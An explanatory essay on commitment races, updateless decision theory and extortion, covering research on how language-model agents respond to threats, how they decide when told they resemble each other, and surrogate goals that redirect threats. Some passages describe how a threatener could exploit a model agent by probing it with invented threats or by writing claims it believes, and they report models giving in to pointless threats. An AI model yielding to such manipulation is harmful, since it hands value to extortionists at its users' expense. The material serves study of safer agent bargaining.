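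Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken, and each can either commit to driving straight before learning anything about the other or wait. If both wait, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, so each loses 0.5 on average. If only one waits, that driver sees the other's commitment and swerves.

| | The other driver waits | The other driver commits |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | You lose 0.5 | You lose 1 |
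| You commit | You lose nothing | You lose 10 |

Deciding whether to commit is itself a game of Chicken, played before the original one. Committing is better if you think the other driver has less than about a 5.3% chance of committing. Suppose Alice and Bob both put that chance at 2%. Each expects to lose 0.2 on average by committing and 0.51 by waiting, so both commit and both lose 10. They chose the best policy given their priors, but both had badly underestimated the chance that the other would commit.

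If two agents knew they reasoned in exactly the same way, each would see that they would either both commit or both wait, and a functional agent would choose to wait. Agents with different priors or methods can't assume that their choices will match.

A commitment is useless if the other side never learns of it, so one of Kokotajlo's commenters suggested wearing a blindfold. If both drivers wear one, neither has a reason to throw out her steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is much like making a commitment. A blindfolded driver has committed to acting on her prior, and hopes that the other driver will see this and adjust.

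### Winning by thinking less

An agent with limited computing power can also commit early by cutting its thinking short. Suppose Alice thinks for one second and commits to daring. Bob thinks for an hour, works out what a one-second thinker would do, and concludes that he should swerve. He loses 1 because he thought for long enough to take account of Alice's reasoning, while she took no account of his. This is true regardless of who finished first. If both understand this, both have a reason to stop thinking and commit.

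Being updateless about observations doesn't solve this problem. The output of Alice's procedure is a mathematical fact, which Bob can calculate without observing anything. He could be updateless about calculations too, and act on the probabilities he had before doing them, but then he would be relying on views he held when he had hardly thought about the matter.

Martín Soto, who has worked on this problem with Demski, argues that the trade-off between learning and strategic advantage is unavoidable. If your choice in a game of Chicken depends on what the other driver does, you will never crash, but he can control your choice through his actions. You can prevent this by ignoring what he does, but then you may crash. Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't avoid the trade-off, because that decision would itself depend on everything you had learned, so others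 could still influence it.

The trade-off would be easy to manage if you knew where each fact would matter, but usually you don't. If you did, you could commit to using a digit of pi in a quiz and ignoring it in a game where knowing it would hurt you. Many theories fall between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and which one looks best depends on your prior. Agents with different priors may therefore choose different theories and clash.

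A commenter on Soto's post proposed updating on everything you calculate and nothing you observe, so that you never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that the two kinds of information can be cleanly separated. He also pointed out that other agents may not follow this rule, and may still try to gain by committing before thinking.

Soto isn't sure which kind of agent would do better in the long run. An updateless agent stakes a great deal on its early beliefs and so risks ruin, like a gambler who bets everything whenever the odds look good. Agents who update more are less likely to be ruined this way, but they may lose most of their resources to bullies.

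### Lizards in the prior

A prior can also favour giving in for reasons that have nothing to do with the threatener. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes an agent whose prior gives some probability to having been born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards admire agents who update, and reward anyone whose policy matches what such an agent would do.

Demski applies this argument to another puzzle, but it also works for blackmail. Agents who update will pay in Mechanical Blackmail. If you adopt their policy, you lose $1,000 to the blackmailer on Earth but would get the reward in Lizard World. If your prior for Lizard World is 1%, paying is the better policy when the reward is above $99,000. You would keep paying even after decades of evidence that you live on Earth, because an updateless agent still gives Lizard World its prior probability of 1%.

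In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one commenter pointed out that the prior might contain as many worlds that punish this behaviour as worlds that reward it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything cancels out. Another commenter said an ordinary agent could have a similar problem if it believed a god would reward it after death for not eating apples. Demski agreed, but said UDT also has to deal with the lizards, which are harder to get rid of.

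Roko's basilisk, an argument posted on LessWrong in 2010, describes a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. By then, punishing them can't change what they did, so the threat is useful only if people foresee it and give in. A policy of ignoring such threats removes that reason for making them. Kosoy similarly writes in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* that anyone who studied beings who might be simulating us would need to commit beforehand to rejecting their blackmail.

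### Changing the prior without updating

An agent's prior may also be wrong because the agent never considered some possibility. Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy drivers. She plans to dare and expects every driver to foresee this and swerve, but the driver in front of her dares. Macé and colleagues call her *closed-minded* if she ignores the new possibility and sticks to her plan.

If she is *open-minded*, she asks what prior probability she should have given to crazy drivers had she thought of them at the start. She then switches to whichever policy looks best under that revised prior and is consistent with what she has already done.

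This differs from updating on the evidence. Suppose Alice decides that her prior for crazy drivers should have been 5%. An agent who updated would reason that a normal driver would have swerved, so this one must be crazy, and would swerve to avoid him. Alice still uses the 5%, so she drives on. She would swerve only if her revised prior were above 10%. For example, it would be 50% if she decided to give normal and crazy drivers equal probability.

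A normal driver who knows that Alice would revise her prior to 50% can exploit this. By daring, he makes her think of crazy drivers, which she would never have done if he had swerved, and so she swerves instead of driving on. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best under its revised prior. They describe a variant that returns to the old policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit the agent. With that variant, Alice crashes into any driver who really is crazy, so Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version.

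Kokotajlo objected that open-mindedness doesn't end the commitment race. A threatener can do something his target has never imagined. The target won't update on the threat, but she will become aware of a new possibility, revise her prior and give in. Threateners would then race to make ever stranger commitments.

One of the post's authors replied that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about crazy drivers all along. With the same prior, she would have chosen to swerve from the start, and normal drivers would have exploited that too. Being open-minded lets her safely keep thinking instead of fixing her policy while she still knows very little.

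The strength of Kokotajlo's objection depends on how she sets the revised prior. If she gives equal probability to every type of driver she can think of, anyone can raise her estimate to 50% by acting crazy. Macé and colleagues suggest the more realistic method of considering the evolutionary processes that shape how other agents reason and what strategies those processes tend to produce. If that leads her to 2%, one strange driver won't change her policy. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that such a prior would be harder to influence than ordinary beliefs, but wants to see how much of the problem this solves.

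Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent may sometimes want to make itself closed-minded. For example, others may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

### How long should a loss go on?

Demski defends open-mindedness mainly because it allows an agent to learn. He begins with counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000 if she predicts that you would have paid her $100 on tails. It lands tails, and she asks for the $100. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average under the prior, so an updateless agent pays. Like someone who refuses a blackmailer after the threat has been made, it accepts a loss for the sake of a policy that looked good beforehand.

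Now suppose the predictor comes back every week forever to ask for another $100 based on the same toss, just as she would have brought you $10,000 every week if the coin had landed heads. The calculation is the same each time, so the updateless agent never stops paying. Demski suspects that many readers would pay happily at first but feel foolish by the hundredth week.

Demski considers a condition he calls Eventual Learning, which allows an agent to ignore a fact for a while but requires it to take every fact into account eventually. An agent that met this condition would eventually stop paying. He doesn't insist on it as a rule of rationality.

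He also suggests treating heads and tails as two parties who bargain over the agent's policy. Suppose you have $500 and the predictor will ask five times. You maximize the product of your final wealth after heads and your final wealth after tails, rather than their average. Maximizing the product is a standard rule in bargaining theory.

| Times you pay | Final wealth after heads | Final wealth after tails | Average | Product |
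|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

The average is highest if you pay every time, even though that leaves you with nothing after tails. The product is highest if you pay twice. An agent that reasoned this way about blackmail might accept moderate losses, but not ruin, to maintain its policy of refusing. Demski admits the idea is hand-wavy and still needs to be worked out.

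A commenter doubted that UDT has any trouble learning. If one envelope holds $100 and opening the other costs you $10,000, an updateless agent can follow the policy of working out which is which and then opening the one with $100. Demski replied with the example of an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should value puppies or rainbows. If rainbows are right, making them is worth 100, and if puppies are right, making them is worth 90. Finding out and then making the right one is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth only 50, so the agent has good reason to find out.

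Now suppose that whichever value is right also applies to what the agent makes in the other possible world. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if rainbows are right, or 100 on average, while finding out which value is right is still worth 95. The updateless agent therefore makes rainbows whatever evidence it sees. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors" and thinks it will be hard to remove them from a broad prior.

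Another commenter argued to Demski that you can't both act on a particular fact and keep the strategic advantage of ignoring it. Demski replied that when similar decisions come up repeatedly, you can act on the fact in some and ignore it in others. The commenter accepted this but said that each individual decision is still just as hard.

In a December 2025 review of the post, Kosoy agreed that an agent can't both learn and remain perfectly updateless. She would be updateless about physical facts but learn about logical ones, much like the commenter who answered Soto.

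One argument for being fully updateless is that an agent who updates has a reason to rewrite itself as one who doesn't. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody he knew of had proved that UDT avoids rewriting itself either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results about when several versions of UDT would preserve themselves.

A commenter on the 2024 post gave a reason to expect exceptions. An agent's choice today may be correlated with different things than its choice later, so today's agent might not want to leave the later choice to its future self. Demski thinks this can be ruled out by assuming that others respond only to the agent's policy, not to how or when the agent works it out, but the commenter considers that a big assumption.

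LessWrong's page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, still describes the approach as an attempt to combine the advantages of updating and not updating.

### Would capable agents race at all?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. His example is a version of the ultimatum game, in which two people get $10 if they agree how to divide it and nothing otherwise. If he thinks $5 each is fair and the other player has committed to demanding $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for a fair share. The same rule works for larger demands:

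| Demand | He agrees slightly less often than | Demander's average is just under | His own average is just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5 | $0.56 |

Yudkowsky responds the same way whether the other player committed early or late. The rule also allows for honest disagreement, since someone who sincerely believes that $6 is fair will still reach a deal about five times in six.

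Alice can use the same method in Chicken. If Bob has committed to daring, she drives on with a probability slightly above 5% and otherwise swerves. He then loses slightly more than 0.5 on average, so he would have done better to wait and toss a coin. The 5% risk raises her average loss from 1 to 1.45. This small extra loss makes commitments unprofitable, but it gains her nothing if Bob committed without considering how she would respond.

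Soares argues that a capable agent shouldn't give in to a threat made because it might work. Only a threatener who would carry out the threat even knowing that it would achieve nothing has any chance of changing the agent's behaviour. And if the agent gave in to people like that, others would damage their own minds to become like them, then hide the evidence. Soares allows that giving in could make sense if nobody the agent might ever meet would do this.

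One of Kokotajlo's critics replied that the threatener can reason the same way as the refuser. If he compromises whenever he meets resistance, he loses bargaining power, so he may adopt a rule of never compromising. Carrying out a useless threat is then the unlucky result of a policy that looked good beforehand, which is the same defense Demski gave for the refuser who finds a bomb in the box. Soto made a related objection to Yudkowsky's rule, that the other player could punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from his own to try to change what they consider fair.

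Dai, who proposed UDT, has thought about this problem on and off since 2009. He says he doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a structural problem he can't solve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution should have.

Kokotajlo accepts that agents who deserve to be called rational will probably handle commitments well. He expects that many agents will have inherited or learned ways of resisting bullies, which gives others less reason to bully. Like Jenkins, he notes that governments can keep kidnapping rare even though most families would pay. But he treats commitment races as a priority, because people may build agents that follow standard decision theory and lack those defences.

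## AI systems that face threats

The agents Kokotajlo worries about would be software, and a threatener can learn far more about a program than about a stranger. Someone with a copy of a program can read its code or test it with made-up threats, while kidnappers have to guess at a family's resolve from what other families did.

Self-driving cars already face a mild version of this. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) cites reports of people bullying cautious ones. Suppose a developer picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and the careful style does better because it causes fewer accidents. But once careful cars are common, other drivers learn that these cars give way, so they cut them off. The careful cars then take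 much longer to arrive and lose some of their safety advantage.

Bell and colleagues note that even someone with an agent's source code may be unable to work out exactly how likely it is to take each act, but can estimate the probabilities by running the code many times. The number of runs needed depends on the threat. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher breaks even when her target pays 60% of the time. A hundred test runs will usually measure a program's rate of paying to within ten percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a program that pays 40% of the time from one that pays 80%. In Mechanical Blackmail, a victim who pays 99.8% of the time is safe if the blackmailer knows that figure. But the blackmailer would need about 1,500 test runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a refusal. After a hundred runs she would probably have seen none, and might well conclude that the program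 always pays.

### Which of these conditions hold today

Developers routinely run copies of the same language model for huge numbers of users. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues observe in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that agents dealing with each other often run on the same model family. Exact copies of an agent are much rarer, because they must have the same underlying model, rounding of the model's stored numbers, surrounding software and instructions.

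Testing how a model responds to threats is also easy. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) sent models about a hundred invented threats and sampled 20 responses to each. A threatener could do the same, although the results might not carry over to an agent whose instructions she hasn't seen.

The researcher in the stories makes perfect predictions by reading code, but doing this with a language model remains conjecture. The developers of most leading commercial models keep the weights private, and Oesterheld and colleagues couldn't even get the probabilities these models assign to possible answers. Someone who has the weights can run the model as often as she likes, but she still learns about it by sampling its answers.

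A reputation for refusing can be worth more when many copies of a model share one policy. In Mechanical Blackmail, a refusal has to prevent 999 later threats to break even. Almost no one faces that many, but the copies of a popular model together might. The user whose agent refuses is still in the position of a hostage's family, but the developer, who sets the policy for every copy, is more like a government.

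### What trial and error teaches

Soares and Fallenstein used Retro Blackmail to argue that a developer must get an agent's decision theory right before the first version exists. But whatever language models have in place of a decision theory comes from training, since their developers don't write one into them.

In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, a program tries different acts, receives numerical rewards, and comes to favour the acts that earned more. A *value-based* learner estimates how much reward each act brings in each situation. It usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes explores by trying another. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it takes each act in each situation. Bell and colleagues asked what a value-based learner does when its rewards depend on its policy as well as on its act.

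In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability that the learner will take only the opaque box, and it fills that box with the same probability. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent box is always worth 5.

| Chance of taking one box | Average reward when it takes one | Average reward when it takes both | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
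| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The learner's estimates track the two middle columns, where taking both boxes is worth 5 more in every row. So the learner takes both boxes more and more often, and its overall average falls from 10 towards 5.

Bell and colleagues prove a general theorem about learners of this kind. Suppose the learner almost always ends up taking the act it rates highest, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Any policy it settles on must then be ratifiable in every situation it keeps encountering. This means that, as in Jeffrey's test, each act the policy takes must be the best one available, given that the learner follows that policy. Always taking one box fails this test, although it earns twice as much as always taking both.

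The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will settle on anything. In Death in Damascus, where the man must choose between two cities and Death has predicted his choice, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always goes to whichever city it rates higher can't do that, so it never settles. In simulations of a similar problem, learners that randomise more gradually often settled on a ratifiable mix, provided they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

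The condition is also weaker if the learner stops exploring. The acts it still takes must then be equally good, but an act it has given up may be better without the learner finding out. Any policy that always takes the same act, such as always taking one box, meets this weaker condition.

### Could a learner discover that refusing pays?

Bell and colleagues don't discuss blackmail, so what follows is an inference from their theorem. It uses the sums in Counterfactual Blackmail and assumes that the threatener knows the probability *x* that the learner will pay and makes her threat with that same probability.

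| Chance of paying (*x*), and of a threat | Loss from paying once threatened | Loss from refusing once threatened | Average loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | $150 million | $0 |
| 10% | $100 million | $150 million | $14.5 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $150 million | $62.5 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $150 million | $100 million |

The learner compares its acts only after a threat has arrived, and at that point paying is always $50 million cheaper. Each time it learns this, it becomes more likely to pay, which brings more threats. If its behavior stabilizes while threats keep coming, it must end up always paying, which has the highest average loss in the table.

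A learner that starts out refusing threats can be relied on to keep refusing only while nobody threatens it. Each threat gives it a chance to try paying and learn that this costs less than refusing. If the threats stop before it learns this, it can go on refusing. The habit of refusing could therefore survive training that contains few threats, but not unlimited practice with threats it has failed to prevent.

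The result is different if threateners respond to the learner's record instead of its policy, as in the chain-store game. An ordinary learner that can see its record and gives enough weight to later rewards can learn that refusing deters later threats, just as it learns any other effect of its actions.

A value-based learner should also refuse the termite letter. Suppose the predictor knows only how likely the learner is to pay, and forecasts by tossing a coin with the same weighting. Once the letter has arrived, the state of the house doesn't depend on what the learner does next, so keeping the $1,000 is always better. (Demski's learners, which paid, faced a researcher who could foresee each act.) This kind of training therefore seems to produce an agent that refuses the letter but pays the blackmailer, as a causal agent does.

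This may not apply to language models. Developers usually train them with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of acts directly, and Bell and colleagues leave those methods for later work. Those methods could well push models towards CDT in a similar way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions an argument that reinforcement learning may favour CDT, because many of its algorithms select acts that cause high reward. But language models also learn from human writing, which contains many arguments for one-boxing.

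Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies. In the blackmail example, it would then compare the figures in the last column and choose never to pay. The researchers don't know how practical this would be outside simple problems.

### What language models say they would do

Reinforcement learning may push language models towards CDT, but their answers to written questions don't obviously show it. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some test understanding, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case, and others ask what the model itself would do. According to Anthropic's summary of the results, models that understood the theories better also tended to favour EDT. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7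 in 2026.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a larger test called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about the model's own attitudes. Oesterheld wrote most of them. Random guessing would get 40% of the 407 right, and a perfect score should be achievable because a second expert checked every answer.

The forum post *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* describes a much less formal check, in which all the major models took one box. Its author calls it an exploration and suggests that the models may be repeating the views of people who write about decision theory online.

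None of this shows that the models would resist extortion. Evidential and causal agents both pay in Mechanical Blackmail, so a model that moves from CDT to EDT still pays there, and now also pays when it receives the termite letter. A better test would use cases where ordinary EDT gives a different answer from both FDT and the kind of EDT that chooses a policy before updating. In a forum comment, Emery Cooper sorted the attitude questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. After setting aside questions that also measured something else, 17 remained. All three theories give the same answer on 13 of these, so the model departed from all of them. Ordinary EDT differs from the other two theories on only two questions, which is too few to tell whether the model leans towards choosing policies.

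### Agents that hear they are alike

A functional agent refuses a blackmailer because it treats her prediction as linked to its own choice. Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models act on such links. They had nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma, told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each similarity score.

Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the scores, the models behaved very differently from each other:

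| Model | Behaviour as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defects at 0%, and reaches full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every score, including 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates in seven of ten decisions at 80%, then falls back to none |
| GPT-4o | Mixes the two acts at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

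The models' written reasoning helps explain the pattern. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as they did, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma (2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector), a score of 70% makes cooperating worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and defecting worth 1, so a model that reasons this way cooperates. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as a causal agent would.

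The models rarely checked whether the score meant anything. Gemini and Claude responded to the score even when it was random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

Whether refusing extortion is the better policy for an agent depends on whether the threatener has predicted the agent's response or threatens everybody. An agent that believed whatever it read about this would have a serious weakness, because the threatener could write that she threatens everybody and that refusing won't deter her. An agent that would otherwise have refused might then pay.

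### How models respond to threats

Oesterheld and colleagues tested threats more directly, using 101 scenarios that GPT-4 drafted and the researchers corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in the company's directory, and the model can only give in or refuse.

In early trials, some models seemed never to give in. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues think this happens because pointless threats are rare in the text that models learn from. If someone in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves otherwise, the other person probably has some reason to care about the bread.

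The instructions in the main experiments were rewritten to make the models' responses more varied and to discourage giving in to pointless threats, so the rates don't show how a model would respond without those instructions. But a tendency to give in to pointless threats matters to anyone deploying an agent, because even a threatener who can't do any harm could exploit it.

### Redirecting the threat

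Oesterheld and colleagues built the scenarios to test *surrogate goals*, an alternative to refusing. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that you give an agent so that people threaten something harmless instead of something you value. Tobias Baumann described the idea in 2017.

In one example, Bob has an AI agent, and Alice, who wants Bob out of the local market, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob therefore makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as it does about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get her way. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

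Suppose staying in the market is worth $600 to Bob, his leaving is worth $300 to Alice, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000. Suppose also that the agent gives in to 70% of such threats.

| | Alice threatens advertisements | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's average loss | 0.7 × $600 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $720 | 0.7 × $600 + 0.3 × $0 = $420 |
| Alice's average gain | 0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $100 = $180 | 0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $100 = $180 |

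Bob is $300 better off on average and Alice is no worse off. Economists call a change that helps someone and hurts nobody a Pareto improvement. Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe* Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off than the original way would have. Bob doesn't need to work out whether Alice will make a threat or how often his agent should give in, because the surrogate goal leaves both unchanged.

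### What has to hold

Alice must believe that the agent cares about burned money. If she doubts this, or knows the agent only from an old copy of its code, she will threaten the advertisements as before.

The agent must also care about both threats equally. Suppose it realizes that burning money does Bob no harm, and so gives in to that threat only half the time. Alice would then gain 0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $100 = $100 on average by threatening to burn money, so she would go back to the advertisements, which bring her $180. She would also go back to them if the harmless threat cost more to carry out. If she had to burn $150 to have the same influence on the agent, her average gain would drop to $165.

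Even when everything matches, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, because both threats bring her $180. Bob could give her a reason by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats about advertisements. If it gave in to 65% of them, they would bring her only $160. But if she didn't understand the arrangement and made those threats anyway, Bob's average loss would rise from $720 to $740.

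A surrogate goal won't deflect some threateners, such as the arsonist who enjoys fires and gains nothing from burning his own money. The goal might also attract new threats, because anyone with $100 can threaten to burn it, while running an advertising campaign takes some skill. Each such threat would cost Bob $420 on average. Bob's advantage depends on the harmless threat replacing the old one without attracting people who would otherwise have left him alone.

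### Compared with refusing

Bob could instead have his agent refuse every threat. If Alice threatens only when she expects to gain, refusing is better for him:

| Bob's agent | Bob's loss if Alice threatens only for gain | Bob's loss if she threatens anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in 70% of the time | $720 | $720 |
| Gives in 70% of the time, with a surrogate goal | $420 | $420 |
| Always refuses | $0 | $1,000 |

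Suppose that everyone who would threaten an agent that has a surrogate goal uses the harmless threat. Refusing is then better for Bob than having a surrogate goal if fewer than 42% of them would still threaten a known refuser with advertisements. Above 42%, the surrogate goal is better. That threshold depends on the invented sums, but the same comparison works with other sums. A surrogate goal reduces the damage from threats that people carry out but not the money or concessions that the agent gives up, so it does little for an agent that nearly always gives in.

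Refusal also takes away the $180 that Alice expected to gain, so she has a reason to fight it, for instance by committing herself before Bob's agent does. Surrogate goals don't harm the other party, which Oesterheld and colleagues count as an advantage, so they give Alice no such reason. But someone who believes extortionists deserve nothing may not think Alice's $180 is worth protecting, and paying it encourages her to threaten other people.

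### Getting a model to care about burned money

Oesterheld and colleagues tried several ways of giving language models this surrogate goal. The simplest was to explain the goal in the instructions and ask the model to adopt it. Another was to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on examples where it responds to a threat to burn money as it would to the ordinary threat.

The researchers also tried a method with three separate steps. The model first decides whether a message contains a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrites the message as the ordinary threat, in which the fraudulent company threatens David with rumours. It then responds to the rewritten message in a fresh conversation. That conversation contains no information about surrogate goals, so the model can't refuse on the grounds that the threat is harmless. In a variant, they fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

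Fine-tuning and the three-step method both made responses to the harmless threats closely match responses to the ordinary ones. Simple instructions did much worse. With GPT-3.5, however, the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model often refused to rewrite the threat.

The researchers also checked that the models hadn't started to protect money from burning in general, using 1,216 situations they wrote in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour in these situations by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. Simple instructions changed it by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned in writing before answering, and by more than 10 if it didn't. The three-step method had little or no effect on scores in tests of general ability.

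The paper came out in April 2026 but used models that were already old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers had done the fine-tuning two years earlier. Newer models may follow simple instructions better, which could change the ranking of the methods.

The scenarios are also simpler than many real disputes. For example, David can't run his own advertisements to counter the rumours. If he could, it would be unclear what the matching response to a threat to burn money should be. A real threat may also affect a third party whom the harmless version would not affect.

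The experiments tested only the target's behavior. The scenarios specify which threat the company makes, so they don't test whether a threatener free to choose would switch to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from a target with each kind of threat.
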